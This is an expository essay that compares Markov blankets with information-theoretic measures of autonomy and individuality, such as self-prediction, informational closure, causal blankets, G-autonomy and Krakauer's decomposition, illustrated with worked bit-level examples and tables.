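# Information-theoretic alternatives to Markov blankets for defining individuality and autonomy

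## What a Markov blanket marks off and what a rival criterion must do

Biology, physics and computer science all study individuals: cells, animals, colonies, robots, programs. Their borders are usually clear enough that nobody bothers to define them, but they are less clear for a virus, which relies on the cell it infects for most of its working parts, or for a flame, whose gas is constantly replaced. Researchers have therefore looked for formal criteria for telling, from measurements, what belongs to a system and what to its surroundings. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) imagine visitors to an exoplanet who must identify the individuals there with almost no prior idea of what life looks like.

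Identifying agents is a further task, because a stone, a stored bit and a whirlpool all keep their form over time without being agents. An agent is a system whose actions depend on information about its surroundings and serve its own continuation or goals.

The best-known formal criterion is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. Once you know the values of these variables, the outside gives you no further information about the inside. Judea Pearl coined the term for networks of random variables. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later built the free-energy principle on it, the theory that if a persisting system has a Markov blanket, one can describe its internal states as if they inferred the external ones. Rival criteria instead consider how well a system predicts its own next state, whether its parts form an irreducible causal whole, or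 whether its information about its surroundings keeps it in existence. Nearly all of these rivals use the same few quantities.

### The measures

Entropy, written H, is uncertainty in bits. For a variable S whose states s have probabilities P(s),

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s),

so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another: I(S;R) = H(R) − H(R|S), where H(R|S) is the uncertainty about R that remains once S is known. If R copies a fair coin flip S with a one-in-ten chance of error, H(R) is 1 bit and H(R|S) is 0.47 bit, so the mutual information is 0.53 bit.

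The conditional mutual information I(S₂;R|S₁) = H(R|S₁) − H(R|S₁,S₂) is the amount by which learning S₂ reduces uncertainty about R when S₁ is already known. The readings of two thermometers in one room share a lot of information, but almost none once the room's true temperature is known.

Synergy is information that two sources give only together. Let X and Y be independent fair bits and let Z be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ. Neither X nor Y alone gives any information about Z, but together they determine it. Knowing a third variable can also create a dependence as well as remove one. In this example, X and Y share no information by themselves, but once Z is known they share a full bit, because X then determines Y.

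An observer can estimate all of these quantities by watching, whereas an intervention involves setting a variable and seeing what changes. A falling barometer predicts rain well, but turning its needle by hand does not cause rain.

### A chain of three bits

In these terms the blanket condition is a single equation:

I(internal; external | blanket) = 0.

In a simple example, an external bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A blanket bit copies the external bit, an internal bit copies the blanket bit, and each copy flips independently with probability 0.1. The internal bit matches the external bit if neither copy flips or both do, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Knowing the external bit therefore reduces uncertainty about the internal bit from 1 bit to about 0.68 bit, so the two share about 0.32 bit of information. Once the blanket bit is known, however, the internal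 bit matches it with probability 0.9 whatever the external bit is, so the conditional mutual information between the internal and external bits given the blanket bit is zero.

A house wall has the same position between outdoor and indoor temperature. The two temperatures rise and fall together, but when the windows are shut, the weather affects the room only through the wall. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) gives biological examples, such as the membrane of a cell or the sensory receptors and muscles that bound a nervous system.

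An open window violates the condition, though perhaps only slightly. If the internal bit copies the external bit directly one time in five, the conditional mutual information rises from zero to about 0.02 bit. Real measurements will nearly always show some leakage, so someone has to decide how much a blanket may have.

The three-bit example leaves out time. A wall warms slowly and a room more slowly still, so the indoor air temperature reflects yesterday's weather in a way that today's wall temperature does not fully record. The wall's current temperature can therefore fail to screen off the inside from the outside, even where the two have no direct contact. Given the wall's complete temperature history, however, the weather adds no information about the indoor air. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) makes the general point that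 a system whose inside and outside do not interact directly has a blanket over paths, meaning whole histories, but its steady-state distribution usually lacks one.

### From a blanket to "as if" inference

*Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (Friston, Wiese and Hobson, 2020) gives a fairly accessible version of the free-energy argument. Suppose a system persists, meaning that it keeps returning to the same range of states. Over a long time, there is then a stable probability p(x) of finding it in any state x. The surprisal of that state, −ln p(x), is high if the system rarely visits it. Random disturbances keep spreading the system out over its possible states, so the distribution can remain stable only if the average motion counteracts the spreading. Part of that motion therefore follows the gradient of surprisal downwards, back towards typical states. The rest circulates among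 states of equal probability.

This holds for anything with a steady state, whether or not it has a Markov blanket. The blanket enters the argument when Friston and his co-authors divide it into sensory states, which the internal states do not influence, and active states, which the external states do not influence. The motion of the internal and active states then depends only on the system's own states (internal and blanket), so both look as if they were working to keep the system within its usual range.

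Each blanket state has a corresponding average internal state and a corresponding probability distribution over external states. If a smooth map connects the two, the average internal state can be read as encoding a belief about the external states. The chain of bits is a simple example. When the blanket bit is 1, the internal bit averages 0.9, and the external bit is 1 with probability 0.9. When the blanket bit is 0, both numbers are 0.1. The average of the internal bit therefore equals the probability that an ideal statistician, seeing only the blanket, would assign to the external bit being 1. The numbers agree because both copies have the same error rate, and nothing in the chain calculates that probability.

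The free energy principle is named after variational free energy, an upper bound on surprisal that statisticians minimise when they do approximate Bayesian inference. The principle also has a formulation for paths through time, which does not require a steady state. *On Bayesian mechanics* calls this formulation the simplest and most general, and notes that it was the original one. Both versions are meant to apply very widely. Friston and colleagues write that "anything that exists must, in some sense, be self-evidencing", meaning that it behaves like something gathering evidence for its own existence.

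Some critics dispute the derivation. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) examines an early six-step version and finds that three of the steps fail. It also notes that in later versions the most likely internal state, rather than the actual one, encodes the belief, and it treats those versions as a different proposal to which its criticism does not apply. Others doubt that blankets are as common as the theory needs. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) reports that not even all linear systems have one, although very weakly coupled systems come close. The networks in organisms have many loops, but *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the expectation that sparse wiring will produce a blanket to networks without loops, where one can read the blanket directly off the wiring diagram.

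The opposite objection, that too many things have Markov blankets, is more damaging for defining individuality. Beck and Ramstead, who work within the free-energy framework, concede that every snapshot of every microscopic element has a blanket, so the definition is too broad to pick out objects on its own. In *Hybrid Life* (2022), Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues credit the free-energy principle with working at several scales at once, so that a cell, a person and a society can all count as systems, but they also report the worry of Bruineberg and colleagues that without further constraints everything might count as one. A defender of the principle argues in *One person's modus ponens* (2022) that essentially all systems come to have blankets in the appropriate sense as the number of dimensions grows. That may preserve the principle's generality, but it makes blankets nearly useless for telling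 one kind of system from another.

A recent simulation, reported in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026), bears on both complaints. It models a sheet on which two chemicals react and diffuse. Spots of one chemical form, grow, divide, compete for the other chemical and die, so they resemble organisms despite their simplicity. Across about 96,000 observations of single spots, the average concentration in a spot's core and the average in a ring just outside it shared 0.075 nats of mutual information (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

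The natural candidate for a blanket is the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge, but conditioning on that flow raised the dependence to 0.130 nats. As in the XOR example, the flow depends on both sides, in this case on the difference between their concentrations, so once the flow is known, the concentration on one side provides information about the other. A variable like this, which is a joint effect of the two things it should separate, is called a collider. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge instead only brought the dependence down to 0.061 nats.

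A band of the surrounding sheet about as thick as a spot's radius did work, leaving at most 0.005 nats. Pearson then ran the same test on empty discs away from the spots, and an even thinner band screened those. So the visible edge of the spot was not a blanket, and blank patches of the sheet had blankets too. The test covered only one model at one setting of its parameters, and it used coarse averages to represent whole regions. An advocate could also answer that the theory never covered this model, since *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* allows that nobody has established comparable descriptions for certain reaction-diffusion systems. Still, the result for empty discs is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a blanket to mark an individual.

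In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston and several co-authors answer the charge that the blanket criterion admits too much. They call anything with a blanket a "particle". Active particles differ from inert ones in having active states, through which they affect their surroundings. Some active particles are "strange", meaning that their active states influence their internal states only through their senses. A strange particle's own actions are then among the hidden causes it appears to infer. This gives it an apparent agency that a stone lacks, because a stone has a blanket but infers nothing about its own actions.

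This does distinguish the strange particle from the stone, but it does so through an extra condition on which states influence which, since both have a blanket. The condition also looks fairly easy to meet. In a thermostat, the heater affects the switch only through the room and the temperature sensor, so a thermostat seems to qualify, at least weakly. Friston and colleagues had earlier proposed a graded scale instead, from protozoa to people, based on how far into the future a system's apparent beliefs extend.

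### Five questions for any criterion

The problems with Markov blankets suggest tests for rival criteria. The first is whether a criterion can find a boundary or only score one already drawn. Pearson outlined the spots by image processing and then tested the outlines. Most work on the free-energy principle does even less, since according to Beck and Ramstead it usually assumes that a blanket exists and specifies its location in advance. They offer an algorithm that searches for the boundary. It labels each microscopic element as internal, boundary or external, and selects the labelling that gives the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour.

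A criterion can rest on correlation or on intervention, and the blanket equation rests on correlation alone. If the chain of three bits is reversed, so that the internal bit is the fair one and the external bit sits at the end, every probability in the example stays the same. An observer therefore could not tell a system that registers its surroundings from one that drives them. Someone who sets the internal bit by hand can tell, because the external bit responds in the reversed chain but not in the original. Friston's division into sensory and active states does restrict the direction of influence, but that restriction does not follow from the screening condition. Pearson reports that Bruineberg and colleagues criticize writers on the free-energy principle for conflating the two.

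Living things replace their material, so a third question is whether a criterion can follow a system whose parts change. Ordinary treatments tie the blanket to fixed components, so a flame travelling along a fuse does not count as a thing. Beck and Ramstead let each element's label (inside, boundary or outside) change over time. The boundary of the flame is then the moving point between burnt and unburnt fuse, and an element can leave the inside only by passing through the boundary.

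The hardest test for a rival criterion is whether it excludes things that merely persist. Beck and Ramstead point out that if an object must have fixed components, any stretch of unburnt fuse counts as one. Their preference for simple descriptions solves this problem, but it picks out good objects, not agents. For example, it successfully picks out Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of swinging steel balls.

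The last question is whether the criterion can be computed. Finding blankets is NP-hard even when they stay still, so no known method works for every large system, and the number of candidates grows very quickly with the number of components. Checking even one candidate is hard. The full state of Pearson's sheet has about two million variables, too many to estimate mutual information directly, so he worked with averages. Averaging can lose dependence between two regions but cannot create it, so for regions fixed in advance, a positive result on the averages counts against the candidate blanket. A result of zero shows much less, because averaging may have removed the dependence.

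## Autonomy as self-prediction, worked out on a one-bit system

A cell's state one minute from now depends partly on its current state and partly on what its surroundings do to it. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed measuring a system's autonomy as the system's own contribution to its future state, in bits. The measure requires only a record of how the system and its environment change over time, not a Markov blanket between them. It assumes that someone has already drawn the boundary between the two, and scores that boundary rather than finding it. Bertschinger and colleagues call the proposal tentative, largely because when a system and its environment affect each other, it is unclear how much each contributes to what happens next.

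### Two ways to divide the credit

Write S for the system's present state, E for the environment's present state and S' for the system's next state. Together, S and E give this much information about S':

I(S';S,E) = H(S') − H(S'|S,E).

Subtracting H(S'|S) and adding it back splits the total into two parts:

I(S';S,E) = [H(S') − H(S'|S)] + [H(S'|S) − H(S'|S,E)] = I(S';S) + I(S';E|S).

Here I(S';S) is self-prediction, written A*, which is the information the system's present state gives about its next state. The remainder, I(S';E|S), is non-closure, written nC, which is the information the environment adds about that next state once the system's present state is known. A system with zero nC is informationally closed.

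The same step with H(S'|E) in place of H(S'|S) gives a different split:

I(S';S,E) = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E).

The last term is conditional autonomy, A, the information that the system's state gives about its next state once you know the environment's.

A* and A differ because S and E often carry the same information. For example, whether a puddle is frozen today and today's air temperature both help predict whether it will be frozen tomorrow, and much of the information they provide is the same. A* attributes this shared information to the puddle, while A attributes it to the weather.

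Since both splits have the same total, A* + nC = A + I(S';E), and therefore

A* − A = I(S';E) − nC.

This difference is the system's non-trivial informational closure. A sealed box is trivially closed because nothing outside affects what happens inside. Closure is non-trivial if the environment predicts the system's next state but the system's current state already contains that information. For example, if a plant has an internal clock that opens its leaves at dawn, the sun's position predicts when the leaves will open but adds little to what the clock already predicts. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the environment can still causally influence a closed system, provided the system's own state already predicts that influence.

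The plant's clock behaves rather like a model of the day. Bertschinger et al. (2006) suggested that non-trivial closure might capture modelling in general, whatever the system is made of and whether or not it contains a recognisable representation. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) examines this suggestion in a case where the modelling is explicit, with a statistical rule updating a set of numbers as random data arrive.

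Which autonomy measure is appropriate depends on who influences whom. If the system cannot affect its environment, as a puddle cannot affect the weather, the environment is the natural candidate for the source of the overlap, and A is the fairer measure. If the system fully controls its environment, the environment's state largely reflects what the system has done. Conditioning on that state would discount the system's own contribution, so Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A* instead. An earlier working paper by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues gave the same advice, but the 2008 version added the condition that A should be used only if the environment does not interact synergetically with the system, and a one-bit system is enough to show why.

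### Four one-bit systems

In each system below, S is one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 across runs. A random environment is a fresh fair coin flip at every step. A frozen environment keeps one value throughout a run, but that value varies between runs.

| System | Rule | A* | A | nC | I(S';E) | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit, random environment | S' = S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
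| Copier, random environment | S' = E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR bit, random environment | S' = S XOR E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Matched copier, frozen environment | S' = E, with S = E from the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

S and E together always determine S' completely, so the total is one bit in every row and only its division changes. (Bertschinger and colleagues condition A on the environment's whole history, not just its present state, but that would change none of these entries.)

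The copier's present state has no effect on its next one, so both measures give it zero autonomy. The XOR bit flips whenever the coin lands on 1. Neither S nor E alone predicts S', so A* is zero, but S determines S' once E is known, so A is a full bit. Likewise, E determines S' once S is known, so nC is also a full bit. The two autonomy measures therefore disagree completely about a system that depends equally on itself and on its surroundings, and non-trivial closure is negative.

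The stored bit has the maximum score on both autonomy measures and is perfectly closed, yet it is little like an agent, since it takes in nothing and does nothing. More storage raises the score, because A* is limited only by the entropy of the system's state. An unplugged memory card holding a gigabyte of random data would have an A* of eight billion bits. In a research report summarising the work, Bertschinger (2009) describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and for systems this simple the two are nearly the same.

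The score of a stone that never moves depends on which runs the observer includes, which has nothing to do with agency. If we consider only the stone's actual position, it scores zero, like a bit stuck at 1 in every run, because a variable with a single possible value has no entropy to predict. If we consider all the places where the stone might have been lying, it scores several bits.

The matched copier's state perfectly predicts its next state but has no effect on it. The bit is 1 now because the environment is 1, and it will be 1 at the next step for the same reason, so A is correctly zero. If a stored bit instead writes its value onto the environment at every step, the two also always agree, and the values are again A* = 1, A = 0 and nC = 0. This time A is wrong, because the bit does maintain itself. When the bit and its environment always agree, observation alone cannot show which one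 controls the other.

An observer who watches only the system can also easily overlook the environment. Krakauer and colleagues prove that informational closure implies what they call sufficiency, which means that the system's earlier states add nothing to the prediction once its present state is known. The proof assumes that the present states of system and environment together contain everything relevant to the next step. Under that assumption, a system whose earlier states do improve the prediction cannot be closed. Sufficiency does not imply closure, however, as the copier shows. Its record is a string of independent coin flips, so its earlier states never help predict the next one, but it is not closed because every flip comes from the environment.

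### An agent moving in space

Bertschinger and colleagues tried their measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life, and a model of a self-producing cell. They report that these studies showed how much depends on the distinction between system and environment, which had seemed unproblematic at first.

A walker in a corridor of six cells is enough to produce the difficulty. At each step it moves one cell in the direction it is facing, and it turns round whenever it reaches an end. Its internal state is the direction it faces, left or right, and its environment is its position. The process repeats every ten steps.

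The walker keeps its heading four times out of five, so its present heading gives only 0.28 bit about the next one, and nC is 0.72 bit. If you already know the walker's position, its present heading helps predict the next one only in the two middle cells. Anywhere else, the walker is at an end or one step from it, and after the next step it will face away from that end whichever way it faces now. The walker is in the middle cells 40 per cent of the time, so A is 0.4 bit.

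When we condition on the environment's history, as the original proposal requires, A falls to zero, because two successive positions already show which way the walker has been going and its heading adds nothing. But the positions show the heading only because the heading produced them. In the middle of the corridor, the walker's own state determines which way it will face next, and A does not count this because that state can be inferred from the positions. A* does better there, but it was meant for systems with full control of their environment, and the walker does not control the walls.

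Heading and position together determine their own next values, so if we count position as part of the walker, the system is closed and A* rises to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Krakauer and colleagues show that neither autonomy measure can fall when the system is expanded to include more of its environment. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the border is in the right place, and they need further conditions to identify individuals with these measures. They then distinguish three kinds of individual.

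### Autonomy by intervention

Flipping S from outside distinguishes the matched copier from the bit that maintains itself. The copier returns to the environment's value at the next step, whereas the self-maintaining bit keeps its new value. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, use this kind of experiment to define a measure of information flow in bits. They compare it to tracing a river by pouring in dye. Two parts of a system can share information because of a common past, even if none passes between them, so the dye has to come from outside for its arrival downstream to show a flow.

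For a system's influence on its own next state, with the environment held fixed, their definition becomes

I(S→S' | Ê) = Σ p(e) Σ p(s|ê) Σ p(s'|ŝ,ê) log₂ [ p(s'|ŝ,ê) / p̄(s'|ê) ],

where the sums run over e, s and s'. A hat marks a variable that the experimenter sets by hand, and p̄(s'|ê) is the average of p(s'|ŝ,ê) over the values of s. The formula has the same shape as conditional mutual information. The difference is that its probabilities describe what happens after S and E are set. The flow is zero if setting S makes no difference.

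Their best example uses two bits that start out opposite and alternate forever: (0,1), (1,0), (0,1). In one version, each bit copies the other. In the second, each bit inverts itself regardless of the other. Both versions produce the same record, so every observational measure must have the same value for both. Transfer entropy, for example, which is nC calculated from whole histories instead of present states, is zero in both. But Ay and Polani's information flow from either bit to the other is 1 bit in the copying version and 0 in the inverting version.

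Under this definition, the matched copier has zero causal influence on itself, while the self-maintaining bit has one bit. This resolves the ambiguity that neither A* nor A could resolve. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal autonomy measure for the same purpose. Their measure requires the observer to know the interaction structure, meaning which variables act on which.

They concede that synergy remains a problem. For the XOR bit, flipping S with E held fixed flips S', and so does flipping E with S held fixed. The flows from S and E are therefore one bit each, although there is only one bit of S' to explain. Because S and E determine S' jointly, it makes no sense to ask how much of the result is due to the system.

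The result of an intervention can also depend on situations that never arise without one. Ay and Polani consider a bit that copies X, where X and another bit Y always agree because both copy a common source. With Y held fixed, the flow from X is one bit. They then change the rule so that the bit is set by a coin flip if X and Y disagree. Every observation stays the same, but the flow drops to 0.31 bit. In an engineered system, one can often test such cases or look up the rule. This is harder in an organism, since forcing it into a state it never otherwise enters may reveal more about the resulting damage than about how it normally works.

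Intervention distinguishes systems that cause their own future from systems whose present state only predicts it, but this does not help with the stored bit. A passively stored bit stays flipped if someone flips it, so it counts as causing its own future, and its causal influence on itself is one bit, the maximum.

### Autonomy in continuous time series

The measures so far need probabilities for every combination of states, which are hard to estimate when the variables are continuous and the record is short. Anil Seth's G-autonomy needs only regression. *Measuring Autonomy by Multivariate Autoregressive Modelling* (Seth 2007) introduced it, and *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth 2010) developed it. In Granger causality, an idea from economics, one variable causes another to the extent that its past improves predictions of the other's future. G-autonomy applies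 this idea to a variable's influence on itself.

The procedure is to predict the system's next value from the environment's past alone, then to add the system's own past and see how much the prediction improves. In its usual logarithmic form,

G-autonomy = ln (error variance without the system's past / error variance with it).

This is close to A, which also counts only the part of the system's behavior that its environment leaves unexplained. Barnett, Barrett and Seth prove the general connection between the regression and information-theoretic approaches in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. For Gaussian variables, G-autonomy is twice the conditional autonomy A in nats, if A is calculated from full histories.

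Suppose the temperature S of a water tank follows the rule S' = aS + bE + noise, where E is a randomly varying input of heat and a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its temperature that the tank retains from one step to the next. With a long record, G-autonomy, the regression version of the measure, is ln[1/(1 − a²)], whatever the values of b and the noise level. It is 0.29 for a = 0.5, 1.66 for a = 0.9, and 3.92 for a = 0.99. Better insulation therefore raises the tank's G-autonomy without limit, with retained heat taking the place of the stored bit.

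In Seth's own simulation of predation, however, G-autonomy rose as the agents adapted through evolution. Adaptation can therefore increase autonomy in this sense, at least in one model, perhaps because a well-adapted animal does more than react to its immediate surroundings. But high G-autonomy does not imply adaptation, as the tank shows. The method is also observational, so a system driven by a hidden environmental variable can appear to determine itself.

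### Closure compared with a blanket

Informational closure and a Markov blanket both set some conditional mutual information between a system and its surroundings to zero, but they are quite different conditions. A blanket allows any amount of information to pass through it, whereas closure means that no new information reaches the system from its surroundings.

Running the three-bit chain from the previous section through time shows this. At each step, the external bit is a fresh coin flip, the blanket bit copies the previous external bit, and the internal bit copies the previous blanket bit, with a one-in-ten chance of error in each copy. The blanket bit works as a blanket because, once you know it, the external bit adds nothing to the prediction of the next internal bit. But the internal bit is far from closed, since it receives 0.53 bit of new information at every step, all of it through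 the blanket.

A system can also be informationally closed without having a Markov blanket. Two frozen bits that someone set to the same value long ago are each informationally closed, but they share a full bit of information and nothing between them screens it off.

Closure therefore seems the wrong requirement for an agent. An animal that looks before crossing a road is not closed, and looking helps it survive. Non-trivial closure, where the animal expects most of what it sees, might be worth rewarding, but the measure reaches its maximum only when the senses provide no new information. Even the matched copier, which predicts nothing, gets a perfect score.

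### Causal blankets

In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) keep the idea of a boundary through which information passes, but define it by prediction over time. They want to identify, directly from data, perception-action loops in which a system senses its environment and acts on it. They argue that the ordinary blanket condition is not enough for this because it ignores the direction of influence and so cannot distinguish sensory variables from actions.

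They also raise an objection about memory, which they credit to Nathaniel Virgo. If a blanket screens the inside from the outside at one moment, the inside can share no more information with the outside than it shares with the blanket. Someone sitting in a dark room remembers the colour of their front door. Nothing that they are currently seeing or doing carries that information, yet it is in their head and it is about the outside world. The blanket condition forbids this, although such memories are an uncontroversial part of cognition. (A blanket over whole histories, which Beck and Ramstead use, would avoid the objection, because it includes the occasion when the person saw the door.)

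A causal blanket is built from the recorded histories of two interacting processes, X and Y. Two histories of X belong to the same group if they lead to the same predictions about Y's next state for every possible history of Y. The group's label summarizes X, keeping everything in X's past that helps predict Y's next state and nothing else. Grouping Y's histories by what they predict about X gives a summary of Y. If X is the system and Y the environment, the summary of X is the system's "active" variable and the summary of Y is its "sensory" variable. Together, the two summaries form the causal blanket.

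Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on when the room is below 19 degrees and off otherwise. Rooms at 12 and 17 degrees then belong to the same group, because both turn the heater on. The sensory variable is a single bit, cold or not cold, even though the room can have many different temperatures. The active variable is whether the heater is on or off. Identifying these variables doesn't require deciding in advance which component counts as the sensor.

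Rosas and colleagues prove that the summary preserves all of the transfer entropy from one process to the other. The sensory variable therefore accounts for all of the non-closure nC, calculated with histories, and a system is closed in that sense exactly when its sensory variable is constant. For both the copier and the XOR bit, the sensory variable is the environment's current bit. The stored bit's sensory variable is constant because nothing outside the bit affects it.

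The matched copier only copies its environment, yet its sensory variable is also constant, because its own history already predicts everything and the environment's history never improves the forecast. "Causal" here means Granger-causal, and Rosas and colleagues warn that the summaries may not correctly predict the effect of an intervention if part of the system is hidden. The matched copier shows that even a complete record can be misleading if it never includes a mismatch.

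A causal blanket always exists and is unique, up to a relabelling of its values, for any division of any process into two parts. The process need not have a steady state, and its next step may depend on its distant past. This generality makes the construction much easier to apply than a Markov blanket, but it means that having a causal blanket cannot distinguish an organism from the left half of a rock. Rosas and colleagues accept this and instead measure how well the perception-action description fits. The two processes may still be correlated at the next step after both their histories have been taken into account:

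I(X';Y' | history of X, history of Y).

Suppose both X and Y display the result of the same fresh coin flip at every step. Neither history predicts anything, so both summaries are constant, but the two processes always match and this leftover term is one bit. This dependence may be an artefact, for example of measuring too infrequently to detect a fast signal between the two, or it may reflect real synergy, in which the two parts behave as a single whole. If the term is zero at every step, the causal blanket is also a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense for the complete histories of the two processes.

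The leftover term also links the construction to integrated information, one version of which measures how far a process is from the nearest one in which the two parts evolve independently. Rosas and colleagues show that this distance equals the transfer entropy in both directions plus the leftover term. The causal blanket accounts for the transfer entropy but not the leftover term, so two parts that are too tightly integrated do not make a convincing agent and environment.

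That gives a reason to reject some borders, such as one drawn through the middle of a tightly synchronised system, but not a border around something inert. Two stones on opposite sides of the Moon have constant summaries and a leftover term of zero, so the perception-action description fits them perfectly even though no information passes around the loop.

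## Whirlpools, colonies and organisms in the information theory of individuality

Most worker ants never reproduce, and a virus can copy itself only with its host's machinery. Both are awkward cases for any definition of a biological individual that depends on reproduction or on a membrane. Krakauer and colleagues instead define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. The closer this information comes to the maximum possible, the better the evidence that the aggregate is an individual. Krakauer and colleagues hope to discover which systems there are by using A*, A and nC, the same quantities that Bertschinger and colleagues used to score the autonomy of a given system.

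On this view individuality comes in degrees, so a virus can be an individual, but less of one than a cat. Individuality can appear at any level, from a network of genes to a society, and individuals can contain other individuals, as cells contain organelles. New levels appear through coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed measurements with a summary. In a 2014 preprint of the theory, Krakauer and colleagues give the example of proteins, which last longer than the RNA from which a cell makes them. The average density of a protein therefore predicts the cell's future activity better than any single measurement of that activity.

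In principle, an observer can record many variables over time, divide them into system and environment in various ways, and keep the divisions that score well.

### Shared, unique and synergistic information

A* includes the information that S and E have in common, while A leaves it out. Krakauer and colleagues separate out this information using partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010. It divides the information that S and E provide about S' into four parts: information available from either one alone (shared), information available only from the system, information available only from the environment, and information available only from the two together (synergistic).

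Suppose we want to predict whether a bird will migrate on a particular autumn night. Its hormone levels and the length of the day both help, but they provide much of the same information. An old wing injury is part of the bird's state alone, while an approaching storm is part of only the environment. Weight and temperature would be synergistic if cold made fat birds leave and thin birds stay while warmth did the reverse, because neither would then predict migration on its own.

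The familiar quantities are sums of these parts:

A* = shared + unique to S

A = synergistic + unique to S

nC = synergistic + unique to E

I(S';E) = shared + unique to E

Each of the first three quantities measures a form of individuality. A high A* indicates an organismal individual, which shares information with its surroundings through adaptation or learning and also holds much information of its own. Krakauer's examples in Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?* are humans, mammals and birds. A high A indicates a colonial individual, which depends on continual interaction with its surroundings. The 2020 paper mentions microbes here, and Santa Fe Institute's *What is an individual?* (2020) adds coral reefs and spider webs, which are partly supported by their environment. A high nC indicates an environmentally determined individual, such as a whirlpool or a tornado, which disappears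 when conditions change. Krakauer suspects that the earliest life was of this kind.

The difference A* − A, which the previous section called non-trivial closure, is shared minus synergistic information. Krakauer and colleagues interpret it as a balance of nature and nurture. The system already contains most of the information it needs about its environment if the difference is large, but has to keep acquiring that information if it is small.

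The use of these labels changed between the 2014 preprint and the 2020 paper. The preprint assigned colonies to A* − A, on the assumption that it would be high when system and environment interact synergistically. But synergy lowers A* − A, which is −1 for the XOR bit, and the 2020 paper uses A instead. The meaning of nC changed even more. In the preprint, a high value indicates the wrong unit of analysis, "a collection of poorly integrated components", whereas in the 2020 paper it indicates a type of individual. The formula is the same in both versions, so it doesn't determine whether a high nC counts for or against individuality.

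The decomposition is itself in dispute. It has four unknown parts and four equations, but only three of the equations are independent, because A* + nC always equals A + I(S';E), so one more assumption is needed. Suppose S and E are independent fair bits, and S' equals both of them when they agree and is a fair coin toss when they don't. Then A* and I(S';E) are each 0.19 bit, while A and nC are each 0.31 bit. One solution has 0.19 bit of shared information, 0.31 bit of synergy and no unique information. Another has no shared information, 0.19 bit unique to each side and 0.12 bit of synergy. People who think independent sources cannot share information will prefer the second solution, while those who give more weight to S and E making identical predictions about S' will prefer the first.

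Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and use the decomposition only to support intuition. The three scores are ordinary mutual informations and can be calculated without the decomposition. Their interpretation remains unsettled, in particular how much of an organism's A* reflects adaptation to its surroundings and how much is private memory.

### Two coupled units

To show the scores at work, Krakauer and colleagues use a model with two units, a system S and an environment E, each of which is either −1 or +1. Both update at the same moment. The system's rule is

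P(S' = +1 | s,e) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2(δ + αs + βe + γse)]).

The sum in round brackets pushes the unit towards +1 if it is positive and towards −1 if it is negative. A sum of 0 makes both states equally likely, and a sum of 2 gives +1 with probability 0.98. The parameter α is the strength of the unit's memory of its own state, β is the strength of its coupling to the environment, and δ is a constant bias, which is zero below. The joint coupling γ multiplies the product of the two states, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so a strong γ by itself produces a noisy XOR, apart from the labelling of the outcomes. The environment follows a rule of the same form with its own parameters.

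Krakauer and colleagues vary the system's three couplings, first with a random environment and then with a persistent one, whose own memory parameter is 2, so that it keeps its value 98 per cent of the time. Working out the rule at a few points gives these values in bits, with any coupling not listed set to zero:

| System's couplings | Environment | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | random | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
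| β = 2 | random | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| β = 2 | persistent | 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 |
| γ = 2 | random or persistent | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| α = β = 2 | random | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| α = γ = 2 | random | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

With a random environment, a unit with only one kind of coupling is a noisy stored bit, copier or XOR bit. Krakauer and colleagues describe organismal and colonial individuals as indistinguishable when α and β are both strong and γ is zero. This is roughly right if memory dominates: at α = 2 and β = 1, A* is 0.67 and A is 0.71. But at α = β = 2, A is more than 50% larger than A*. Memory and environment cancel whenever they disagree, so the effect of each depends on the value of the other. This produces some synergy even without a joint coupling.

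In the persistent environment, the total information about the copying unit's next state is still 0.87 bit, but most of it now counts as A* instead of nC. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this change as adaptation, because information that used to flow in from the environment is now inside the system. But the unit follows the same rule as before. It is a noisy version of the matched copier, and its A is still zero.

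A whirlpool behind a rock in a steady river depends completely on the current, but both will be much the same a second from now. By the reasoning that applies to the copying unit, the whirlpool's A* should be high and its nC low, which would make it an organismal individual. Its nC would be high only if the river fluctuated in ways that could not be predicted from the whirlpool's present shape. The theory's standard example of an environmentally determined individual therefore gets that classification only in changeable conditions.

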